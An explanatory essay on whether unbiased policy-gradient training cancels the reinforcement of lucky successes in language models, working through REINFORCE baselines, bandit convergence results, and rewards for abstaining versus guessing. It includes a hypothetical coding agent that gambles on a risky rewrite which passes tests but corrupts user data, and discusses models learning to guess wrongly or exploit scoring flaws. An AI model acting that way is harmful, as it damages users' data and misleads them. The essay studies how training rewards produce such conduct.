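# Whether unbiased policy gradients cancel out the reinforcement of lucky successes

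## Lucky successes and how outcome-based training rewards them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers apply it to large language models after the models have learned to predict text, often on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In the simplest setup, an attempt earns 1 if its final result passes and 0 if it fails, regardless of how the model reached that result.

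A model sometimes passes a task partly by luck, by taking a risk that happens to work or guessing the right option out of four. Training then makes that behaviour more likely, and some people fear that models learn to gamble as a result. The standard reply is that the basic training rules are unbiased, meaning that the update, averaged over all possible outcomes, points in the direction in which average reward rises fastest. If so, a gamble's losses offset the undeserved credit from its wins.

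### One step of REINFORCE

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one using those probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In the lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods*, Van Roy (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, with a reward at the end if the sequence contains a correct answer. A rollout is one complete attempt, and an outcome reward is a score for its end result alone.

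The basic training rule is REINFORCE. After a rollout with reward R, it changes the model's parameters θ, the numbers that fix all its probabilities, as follows:

new θ = θ + α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(rollout)

Here π(rollout) is the probability that the policy gave to the rollout it produced, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest. The step size α is a small number. The rule subtracts the baseline b from the reward R, and the difference R − b is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The log-probability of a whole rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies the contribution of every token the model wrote, including those in both blunders and good steps.

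The rule also works with b set to zero, though sometimes badly. Van Roy shows this with two slot machines. When one pays with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, plain REINFORCE settles on the better machine. With probabilities of 0.96 and 0.94, its path becomes erratic, because nearly every pull pays and so strengthens whichever machine the policy chose. Subtracting the running average of past rewards fixes this, because an ordinary win then produces almost no update.

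For language models, the baseline usually comes from the rewards of a group of G rollouts sampled for the same prompt. If G is 4 and one rollout passes, the group's average reward is 0.25, so the pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other three, which gives +1 for the pass and −1/3 for each failure. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

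### Luck in the environment and luck in the answer

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) starts with the example of two people who buy lottery tickets, then splits an agent's total reward into a part that its actions caused and a part outside its control. For language-model agents, the second part is less obvious than in a lottery. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a small agent to handle office requests, such as refunds and cancelled orders, through software tools. In one condition the tools failed at random, and in another the grader sometimes marked correct work as wrong. With a fault rate of 25% per tool call, about three quarters of episodes had at least one fault, so two identical plans could earn different scores.

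Sakib divides the variance of the reward into the part explained by the environment's random draws and the remainder, and calls the environment's proportion the luck share. Sakib cautions that the remainder is not pure skill, because the same fault may make one course of action fail without affecting another. When a risky action succeeds, the luck comes from the environment, because the model does the same thing whether the action succeeds or fails.

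A correct guess is different. If option B is the right answer, it is right every time, and the environment adds no chance at all. What varies is which option the model happens to draw. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the success rate on a prompt as

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g

where p_r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and p_g the probability of hitting it some other way. On a four-choice question a blind guess gives p_g = 1/4, so a group of sixteen rollouts with no reasoning in it would still contain four correct ones on average. The formula has an uncomfortable consequence for hard questions. A model that reasons its way to the answer one time in twenty, and otherwise guesses, passes about 29% of the time, and only about 17% of those passes come from reasoning. Within a group, every pass receives the same advantage.

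How often this matters depends on the task. Wang and colleagues count 55.95% of the problems in a well-known mathematics training set as having answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers between −10 and 10. That share overstates the danger, because a random guess succeeds less than 5% of the time even for those small whole numbers, and the hit rates Wang and colleagues give average about 1.5% over the whole set. A model's guesses are presumably better than random, so the real rate could be higher.

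*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolates lucky guesses more directly, in an experiment that tested tool-equipped models without training them. Each prompt had two hidden versions of the facts, one that made the model's likely answer right and one that made it wrong. Of 64 cases that called for evidence, 21 ended in an unsupported answer, of which eleven were right and ten were wrong. The split is nearly even because of the design, so it doesn't estimate how often guesses succeed in general. But an outcome-based reward would have given credit to the eleven right answers, even though they had no more support than the ten wrong ones.

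Faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer is a less clear case of lucky success. *Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) documents solutions that jump to the right result without a valid derivation, and links the jumps to memorization. Recalling an answer from memory may be undesirable, but it is hardly luck, because the answer will be right again the next time the same problem comes up. For the argument about gambling, a lucky success is a rollout that scored well even though the way it acted does not score well on average.

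### The worry and the reply

Suppose a model can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a gamble, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is worse because its mean reward is 0.4. Suppose also that the policy currently picks each action half the time and that the baseline is its average reward, 0.45.

| Action and result | Probability, given the action | Reward | Advantage |
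|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Gamble, won | 0.4 | 1 | +0.55 |
| Gamble, lost | 0.6 | 0 | −0.45 |

A winning gamble gets eleven times the advantage of a safe action. The update after a win depends on the reward of 1, the baseline, and the policy's probability of gambling. The gamble's 0.4 chance of winning affects the update only through the baseline, which is the policy's average reward. If the baseline were held at 0.45, a win would produce the same update even if the gamble always won. The update makes the model gamble more often, which produces more wins for training to reinforce.

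*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a slot machine with two arms. One arm always pays $1. The other pays $50 once in a hundred pulls and otherwise nothing, so it averages 50 cents a pull. If the policy seldom pulls the second arm and it pays out, the sample is a rare action with a very large reward, just as it would be for a real discovery. Osband states that no quantity computed from one sample's reward and probability can distinguish the lucky payout from the discovery.

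The choice of training tasks may make lucky successes matter more. *we need to rl less*, a 2026 forum post, quotes an argument that developers favour tasks which a model probably fails on one attempt but passes within 64. On such tasks a few successes supply most of the positive updates, so the share of them due to luck matters a good deal. The post focuses on models that exploit flaws in the scoring, and makes no claim about gambles.

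The reply is that training also penalizes the losses. In the example, the gamble's average advantage is 0.4 × 0.55 − 0.6 × 0.45 = −0.05, against +0.05 for the safe action. Each loss has a slightly smaller effect than each win, but losses are frequent enough that the average update makes the gamble less likely. The feedback loop also works against the gamble, since a model that gambles more also loses more. A bigger but proportionally rarer jackpot would not help, because a gamble that paid 4 with probability 0.1 would have the same mean of 0.4 and the same average advantage of −0.05.

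Without a baseline, a loss with reward 0 produces no update, while every win raises the gamble's probability. The gamble still becomes less likely on average, because its average upward push is 0.4 per try, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, and the two probabilities must sum to one.

The same reasoning extends to guesses. A blind guess among four options fails three times in four, so any line of reasoning that succeeds more often has a higher mean reward. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) hold that training on checkable answers promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. But if a shortcut passes as often as sound reasoning, an unbiased update favors neither. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose training on checkable answers used only multiple-choice questions and a rule that treated every path to a correct answer as equivalent. It concludes that the model was susceptible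 to learning correct answers without the clinical logic.

Much of the argument on both sides is informal, and little of it is specifically about gambles. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has made points that support each side. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning is terrible because its signal is noisy. In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a problem, three reach the right answer, and in those three "every single token gets upweighted", including the wrong turns. Karpathy (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had answered the opposite objection, that training can discourage good moves. A program learning the video game Pong might return the ball well and then lose the point, and the rule would discourage the good return. He replied that a good return makes winning more likely, so over thousands of games it gets more positive updates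 than negative ones. The two positions are compatible, because single updates can be noisy and still be correct on average.

In a related dispute on the Alignment Forum, Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as something that shapes a model's habits of thought and need not become its goal. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that developers typically update the policy with an estimate of the gradient of the reward. Turner's description could be read as supporting the worry that training reinforces lucky successes, and Christiano's comment as supporting the reply that unbiased gradients cancel this out, but neither man was discussing gambles.

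The formal support is narrower in scope but stronger. Van Roy shows that the average REINFORCE update equals the gradient of average reward. Sakib proves the same equality for the leave-one-out baseline in an environment with random faults, even when all the rollouts in a group share the same random draws.

### What the reply needs

These results hold under conditions, and real training often departs from them.

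- The rollouts must be fresh, meaning that they come from the policy that the update is changing. An older version of the model would have gambled more often or less often. Sakib notes that differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can break this condition too.
- The baseline must not depend on the action it helps to judge. A running average of earlier rewards qualifies, and so does the average of the other rollouts in the group. Including the rollout's own reward is a mild offence: by Sakib's calculation it shrinks the average update by a factor of (G − 1)/G and leaves its direction alone.
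- The rule must not rescale the advantage by a quantity that itself depends on the rewards. GRPO does so when it divides by the standard deviation, and Sakib's proof does not cover that case.
- Training must repeat the choice many times, in steps small enough for the wins and losses to average out. Three gambles in a row all win about 6% of the time, and a model that takes large steps may have changed considerably before the losses arrive.
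- The losses must reach the update. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied methods that instead learn to imitate whatever past behaviour achieved a chosen score. In their gambling task one action pays 1 every time, yet a model that imitates the attempts which earned 1 still gambles a third of the time, because those attempts include the gamble's wins and none of its losses. More data does not correct the error.

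## What the unbiasedness of the policy gradient proves

REINFORCE is provably unbiased, and the proof takes only a few lines. The theorem is about the average update at one moment of training, and it covers gambles because the proof uses only the mean of an action's reward.

### The average update

Let π(a) be the probability that the policy picks action a, and r(a) the mean reward that follows. The policy's average reward is

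J = Σ π(a) · r(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. Changing the parameters θ changes the probabilities but not the mean rewards, so the direction in which J rises fastest is

∇J = Σ r(a) · ∇π(a)

Training cannot compute this sum directly, because it would need the mean reward of every action, including those the policy has never tried. Van Roy gets round the problem with a rule from calculus, ∇π(a) = π(a) · ∇ log π(a), which turns the sum into

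∇J = Σ π(a) · r(a) · ∇ log π(a)

Each term now has weight π(a), the probability that the policy samples that action. The sum therefore equals the average of R · ∇ log π(a) over the sampled actions and the rewards R that follow. The REINFORCE update is that product times the step size.

The last step removes luck from the average update, because the factor ∇ log π(a) depends on which action the policy took and not on how the action turned out. A win and a loss of the same gamble therefore move the parameters along the same line, in proportion to their rewards, and the average update depends on the average reward. An action that always gave a reward of 0.4 would get the same average update as the gamble in the running example.

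Subtracting a baseline b from every reward reduces the expected gradient by b · Σ π(a) · ∇ log π(a), which equals b · ∇ Σ π(a). The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The argument fails if b differs from action to action, because b then has to stay inside the sum. If the software subtracted a separate running average for each action, it would compare the gamble only with other gambles and the safe action only with itself. Every advantage would average out to zero, and training would never teach the policy which of the two actions has the higher average reward.

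*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) defines REINFORCE with a baseline that is independent of the action. Its theorem averages over the randomness in which task comes up, which output the learner draws, and which reward the environment returns for that output. The theorem therefore covers both a tool that fails at random and a guess that happens to be right. It also assumes that the mix of tasks and the probability of each reward for a given output stay the same during training.

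A language model's gamble is usually one step in a longer sequence. It may write forty lines of sound code and then take a risk on the forty-first. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues extend the result to such sequences in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They replace the mean reward of an action with the average return from taking that action in that situation and then following the current policy. Using any function of the situation as a baseline changes the variance of the estimate but not its average. So on average, the update for a mid-task gamble depends on how rollouts end after it, including how well the model, at its current skill level, recovers from a loss. A single rollout gives a very noisy estimate of this return, and Williams found the method especially slow because every step of a rollout shares the credit or blame equally.

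### A gamble against a safe action

With only two actions, the average update reduces to one line. A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so a higher logit means a higher probability. Let π now stand for the probability of the gamble. When the policy samples the gamble, the update changes the gamble's logit by α · (1 − π) · R, where α is the step size. When it samples the safe action, the gamble's logit changes by −α · π · R. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

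average change = α · [π · (1 − π) · (mean of gamble) − (1 − π) · π · (mean of safe action)]

= α · π(1 − π) · (mean of gamble − mean of safe action)

*Small steps no more* (2025) derives the same expression for slot machines with any bounded distribution of rewards, and the expression does not include the gamble's variance. A gamble that yields 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has the same mean as a sure 0.5, so the average change is zero. Unbiased training is in this sense neutral about risk, so it doesn't help a developer who prefers the safe action when the means are equal.

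In the running example, where the policy picks each action half the time, the formula gives 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.025 times the step size. The table breaks this figure down for three baselines.

| Action and result | How often | Change in gamble's logit, no baseline | Baseline 0.45 | Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, won | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.275 | 0 |
| Gamble, lost | 0.3 | 0 | −0.225 | −0.5 |
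| Safe | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.025 | +0.25 |
| Weighted sum | | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

Only some of these columns fit the usual reply that a gamble's losses cancel its wins. Without a baseline, the wins contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1 and the losses contribute nothing. The safe action's own reward outweighs the wins by contributing 0.5 × −0.25 = −0.125. If the safe action had zero reward, every win would reinforce the gamble and nothing would push it back down. With a baseline of 0.45, the losses do outweigh the wins, by 0.0675 to 0.055, and the safe action supplies the other half of the decline. With a baseline of 1, the wins have no effect, the losses push the gamble down, and choosing the safe action pushes the gamble up. The average update is the same in every case because the rewards affect it only through the gap between the two actions' means. As long as the rule stays unbiased, how much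 training "punishes failures" therefore depends on the choice of baseline and doesn't change the average update.

Osband's slot machine, where a dependable arm always pays $1 and a jackpot arm has a 1-in-100 chance of paying $50, shows how unevenly outcomes can contribute to the gradient. If the policy pulls the jackpot arm 1% of the time, the jackpot comes up once in 10,000 updates on average. Without a baseline, each jackpot raises that arm's logit by 49.5 step sizes. Each pull of the dependable arm lowers the same logit by only 0.01 step sizes, but these pulls make up 99 of every 100 updates. The jackpot therefore contributes +0.00495 per update on average and the dependable arm −0.0099, so the jackpot arm's logit falls on average. This expected update is correct, but it includes a jackpot that many training runs would never sample.

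The factor π(1 − π) controls how fast the correction works. It is largest at π = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. For a policy that gambles 99% of the time it is 0.0099, so the same gap in mean reward moves the logit about 25 times more slowly. The slowdown affects good and bad actions alike, since a rare action with a high mean reward also becomes more likely only slowly. If a model gambles almost every time at the start of training, unbiased updates will take a long time to correct it.

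### The average step and the path

The theorem describes the average next step, not where a run of many steps ends. Williams already noted that a run can settle on the worse action even though its average step always points toward the better one. But sampling noise can also make a run end better than one would expect without it.

This happens with three or more actions. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradients in an idealized setting with exact averages and a single prompt. If every output has its own separate logit, that logit moves in proportion to the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. This is the formula above when there are only two actions. With more than two, an action can beat the average without being the best.

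Suppose the model spends 60% of its attempts on a hopeless approach that scores 0, gambles 30% of the time, and takes the safe action 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.17. The gamble's logit rises by 0.3 × 0.23 = 0.069 per unit of step size, and the safe action's by only 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.033. The gamble's logit rises faster even though its mean reward is lower, because the policy samples it more often. Once the hopeless approach has nearly disappeared, the safe action's logit rises faster, but by then the gamble may hold most of the probability, and the correction is slow.

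Shang and colleagues prove that outputs with mediocre rewards can delay training in this way for an arbitrarily long time. The delay doesn't depend on chance, because an action that always gave a reward of 0.4 would gain just as much probability. The effect favours whichever passable behaviour the model already shows most often, so it doesn't consistently encourage or discourage gambling. In a cautious model, it would favour the safe behaviour.

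The full equation has another term because outputs in a real network share parameters, so raising the logit of one output also raises the logits of outputs that the network represents similarly. A gamble could therefore become more likely because it resembles an output that earns good rewards. The theorem still holds in that case, but it concerns average reward over the whole mix of training tasks and does not guarantee that the probability of each bad gamble falls at each step.

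### Rewards that hide losses

The argument so far takes the recorded reward as given. Shang and colleagues distinguish the reward used in training, which they call the proxy, from one that would express what the developer wants. They note that checkable rewards are also proxies, since tests of code are incomplete and checks of mathematical answers usually ignore the intermediate steps. Policy gradients push up the average proxy reward. An unbiased gradient neither favors nor penalizes variance in that reward, and its unbiasedness does not correct for harm the proxy leaves out.

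A coding agent faces a bug it cannot fix. It can report this and stop, which fails the tests and scores 0. Or it can gamble by rewriting a module it does not understand, which passes the tests one time in twenty and otherwise fails them and corrupts the user's data. That failure also scores 0, because the grader only runs the tests. The mean reward is therefore 0.05 for gambling and 0 for stopping. If the agent gambles with probability π = 0.5, the gamble's logit rises on average by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 times the step size, so training correctly reinforces the action with the higher mean reward.

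A baseline would not help. With the policy's average reward of 0.025 as the baseline, the honest report and the corrupted data both get an advantage of −0.025, while the rare pass gets +0.975. If the developer considers corrupted data as bad as a pass is good, the gamble's true mean value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, and the update has the wrong sign. Sampling more rollouts would only make the update have the wrong sign more reliably.

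If the reward subtracted c points for each failed rewrite, the gamble's mean would be 0.05 − 0.95c, which drops below zero once c exceeds 1/19, or about 0.053. So a penalty of about a twentieth of the reward for a pass would be enough to make training discourage this gamble. With long shots, the problem is usually that the reward has no penalty for failure, and only rarely that the penalty is slightly too low.

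Pass-or-fail scoring can favour a gamble only where the safe action does not always pass. If the safe action always passes, its mean score is 1, and no gamble can exceed that. The scoring also gives no extra credit when a risky approach produces a much better program than the tests require. The choice of tasks therefore matters. If developers do prefer problems that a model usually fails, as the forum post *we need to rl less* relays, training happens largely on tasks where honest caution scores close to zero.

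A model that almost never gambles has some protection against the reinforcement of lucky successes. Shang and colleagues show that wrong rewards on outputs with a low initial probability barely change the result of training over a fixed period, but this guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on.

### Guessing against abstaining

The best-documented case of a hidden loss is a wrong answer that is penalized no more than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. This is because some answer has at least a small chance of being right, so its expected score is above 0. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three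 attempts it gave three dates, all wrong.

A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. By the two-action formula, at π = 0.5, guessing gains 0.25/365, or about 0.0007 per unit of step size. This gain is less than a thirtieth of the gamble's decline in the running example, but nothing offsets it. Presumably most of the pressure to guess comes from questions the model has a fair chance of getting right, and the habit then spreads to those where it has almost no chance.

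Kalai and colleagues write mainly about the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. If only correct answers count, the older model scores two percentage points higher. If each correct answer earns one point, a penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. The two models differ in much more than their rewards, so the comparison illustrates how the scoring works but is not evidence about training.

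Training experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics, with an instruction in every prompt to reply "I don't know" when the model did not know. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while wrong answers and refusals earned 0. They report that such training can cut refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. After training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused only 1% of these questions.

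The standard training set contained no deliberately unanswerable problems. The models learned to answer on problems where an attempt could earn reward, and then also gave answers to unanswerable problems. The unbiasedness theorem doesn't cover the unanswerable problems, because its average includes only the training tasks.

### Blaming the reward

Someone who defends the standard reply can accept all of this and blame the reward rather than the estimator. On this view, the reward did not penalize wrong answers, and training found the best policy under that reward. This can be tested by changing the reward and keeping the algorithm, which should change the behaviour if the view is right.

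Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *TruthRL*, training the same models with GRPO under two rewards. The pass-or-fail reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no documents to consult, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

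| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Each trained model does better on the reward it was trained with. The pass-or-fail model gets more answers right, but on the other scale it scores −26.7 points per hundred questions, against +10.5 for the other model. GRPO differs from the plain unbiased rule because it divides by the group's spread, but it did so under both rewards, so this cannot explain the difference by itself. The result supports the defender, but it also supports the people who worried, since the pass-or-fail reward removed every abstention the untrained model had made and turned most of them into errors.

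The two-action formula explains the change. If a guess is right with probability q, its mean reward under the three-valued scheme is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so guessing beats abstaining only when q is above one half. Kalai and colleagues generalize this to any threshold t by deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when q exceeds t. A threshold of 0.9, for example, requires a penalty of 9 points. Rewarding abstention has the same effect. If "I don't know" scores a and an error scores 0, guessing beats abstaining only when q exceeds a. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and that moderate values reduce errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

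Shi and colleagues repaired their reward differently, by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions on which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 73% of the unanswerable problems in their own test set, up from 1%, and 94% of unanswerable factual questions, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy on one standard mathematics test stayed at 70%, but on a small set of competition problems it fell from 55% to 47%.

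The repair barely worked on the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), which went from refusing none of the unanswerable test problems to refusing 1%. The π(1 − π) factor may be part of the reason, since a reward for refusing can reinforce only the refusals the model produces. If so, a corrected reward may not help a model that has already stopped abstaining altogether.

Another approach leaves the model free to guess and scores what it says about the guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q along with each answer, and trained it on

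reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 25% chance of being right. Claiming certainty earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, while stating 25% earns 0.0625. In general an answer with chance p and honest confidence earns p², so the model still does best by giving its most probable answer. Trained on questions that require combining facts from several passages, the model got 62.1% right, against 63.0% with the plain reward. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37.

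The same formula shows that this reward teaches the model to admit when it is guessing but still gives it a reason to guess. Since p² is never negative, a 5% long shot with an honest label still earns 0.0025. The admission may be enough when a person will read and weigh the answer, but the agent that rewrites the module does damage simply by making the attempt.

A repaired reward can also have new flaws, and unbiased training will still optimize it. Damani and colleagues warn against replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts. With that score, an answer that has an even chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even with honestly stated confidence. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0. The model would therefore earn more by giving deliberate nonsense than by giving an answer with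 less than about a 65% chance of being right.

So the defender is right about where the fault lies, but this makes the standard reply less reassuring. The reply establishes that training will not favour a gamble whose recorded mean is too low, but someone still has to make the recorded mean reflect the losses. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set penalties by real-world harm, even for factual questions, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a somewhat arbitrary threshold in the prompt instead. That works when the grader can detect every error. A grader that only runs the tests cannot penalise the coding agent for corrupted data at any threshold, because it does not check the data.

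## Chance within a single training run

An unbiased rule gets the next step right on average, but a developer trains a model through one particular sequence of steps. In the running example, the model chooses between a sure 0.5 and a 40% chance of 1, and is initially equally likely to choose either. With a baseline of 0.45 and a deliberately large step size of 1, a winning gamble raises the probability of gambling from 50% to 63%, a losing gamble lowers it to 39%, and a safe action lowers it to 49%. The weighted average is 48.7%, so on average the update discourages gambling, which is the worse action. But a run that starts with a win is then more likely to gamble than one that starts with a loss, so the two learn from different data from the second step on.

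In policy-gradient training, each update is unbiased given the current policy, but earlier luck helped to form that policy, and the policy generates the next samples. Ordinary statistical estimation has no such loop, because an unlucky sample doesn't change what the statistician measures next. The standard reply that unbiased updates cancel out luck therefore also requires later samples to undo early luck before training ends.

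### Committing to early choices

Researchers study this problem mostly in bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same several actions, or "arms". *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that two baselines can give updates with the same average and the same variance and still lead to different training outcomes. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the lowest-variance value produce equal variance.

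Chung and colleagues tested such pairs of baselines on three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that put about 88% of its probability on the worst action. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs reached the best action. With the lower one, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some of them settled on the action worth 0.7. They call this committal behaviour. A low baseline means that nearly every update reinforces the action just taken, as with Van Roy's two slot machines, while a high baseline means that most samples make the policy less likely to repeat the action, which slows learning but keeps the policy trying the others.

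These tests used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update to the sampled action's logit by that action's probability. This removes the slowdown that plain REINFORCE has when a good action is rare, but it also removes some protection against settling on a worse action, as a simpler test with two actions showed. One action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, so the only luck was in which action the policy sampled. The baseline was −1, which gave the good action an advantage of 2 and the bad one an advantage of 1. Chung and colleagues ran 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the bad action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

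The average step pointed toward the better action throughout, but a single run can still go wrong. With a step size of 0.5 and a policy that starts at even odds, picking the bad action once raises its probability to 73%. A second pick in a row raises it to 84%, a third to 91% and a fourth to 94%. The probability of the better action shrinks so fast that, from the start, the policy has about a 24% chance of never trying it, however long training lasts. Any baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because choosing the bad action would then have made it less likely.

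Lower variance does not reliably prevent a run from settling on a worse action. Chung and colleagues prove that in a problem with three actions, the natural gradient can converge to a worse action with the lowest-variance baseline, while a higher-variance baseline placed between the two highest rewards leads to the best action with probability 1. A developer would have to know those rewards to choose that baseline. In their first test, all the plotted runs that used the more usual baseline, the policy's own average reward, moved toward the best action.

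The pattern also appeared in a task with many steps, a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms. The goals were worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best in the farthest room. Policies trained with low baselines became deterministic sooner and tended to get stuck. With the lowest baseline, they ended up reaching no goal.

With pass-or-fail scoring and no baseline, the policy can converge on whichever passing behaviour it happens to sample first. The worry about lucky successes is therefore partly justified, but this effect does not specifically favour gambles. In a cautious model, the first passing behaviour sampled may well be the safe one.

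### Why plain REINFORCE does not lock in

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced the committal rate in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* to measure how quickly an update rule concentrates probability on an action that keeps being sampled. If the algorithm is made to sample the same action at every step, regardless of the policy's probabilities, the total probability of all the other actions shrinks as the number of steps t grows. The committal rate is the largest exponent κ for which this total shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ.

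The critical committal rate is 1. If the leftover probability shrinks like 1/t, its sum over all steps is infinite, and the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If it shrinks like 1/t², the sum is finite, and the policy may never try anything else. Plain REINFORCE on logits has a committal rate of 1 because each update includes a factor of one minus the probability of the sampled action, which slows the policy's approach to certainty. Under the natural gradient, the leftover probability shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite.

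In the two-action test with a step size of 0.5, the plain rule leaves about a 2% chance that the policy has not tried the better action after ten attempts, and that chance falls to zero with more attempts. Under the natural gradient, the chance stays at 24%. Large steps weaken the plain rule's protection. With a step size of 5, about 9% of plain runs would still not have tried the better action after 10,000 attempts. Chung and colleagues likewise found that plain policy gradients with a negative baseline could stay near the wrong policy for a long time, although they prove that the rule eventually converges.

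Mei and colleagues show that this is a general trade-off. With exact averages in place of samples, the gap to the best policy shrinks exponentially fast under the natural gradient, but only in proportion to 1/t under the plain rule. With samples, an algorithm that has no outside information about which action is best can either reach that action with probability 1, at a rate no better than 1/t, or go faster and risk never reaching it. The natural gradient is of the second kind, as is a rule that divides each update by its own length. Mei and colleagues describe the natural gradient as the prototype for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, so the problem is relevant to methods in use. Their analysis assumes that each action's reward is fixed, so it does not cover actions whose rewards vary by chance.

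*Small steps no more* proves that plain REINFORCE converges to the best action with probability 1, for any constant step size and with randomly varying rewards. In the proof for two actions, the braking factor ensures that the policy samples both actions infinitely often. The average update always favours the action with the higher mean reward, and over infinitely many samples this effect outweighs the accumulated noise. So even if a gamble's mean reward is only a thousandth of a point below the safe action's, training will eventually drive the gamble's probability towards zero, whatever happened early on.

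The theorem assumes that no two actions have the same mean reward. That is a strong assumption for a language model, which can usually phrase a correct answer in several ways that all score 1. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the result also holds with ties. But if a gamble and a safe action tie for best, it is unclear what the theorem should guarantee, because the average update favors neither.

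The more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't bound how long a run can gamble. A run that gambles for its first million steps and then stops gambling is consistent with it.

### How long early luck lasts

Regret, the usual measure of progress in a bandit, is the total reward a policy loses by not always choosing the best action. If regret grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, mistakes become steadily rarer, but if it grows in proportion to that number, the policy keeps making them at a constant rate.

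In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a sharp step-size threshold for problems with two actions. If the step size is slightly below the gap between the two mean rewards, regret is logarithmic on every problem with rewards between −1 and 1. Above the threshold, regret can grow much faster on some problems.

The running example has a gap of 0.1, so a step size of 0.05 is within the safe range. If training starts from even odds and uses no baseline, the bound of Baudry and colleagues limits the average number of gambles to about 740 in the first 10,000 attempts and about 970 in the first 100,000. With steps in this range, the losses cancel out the reinforcement from early wins.

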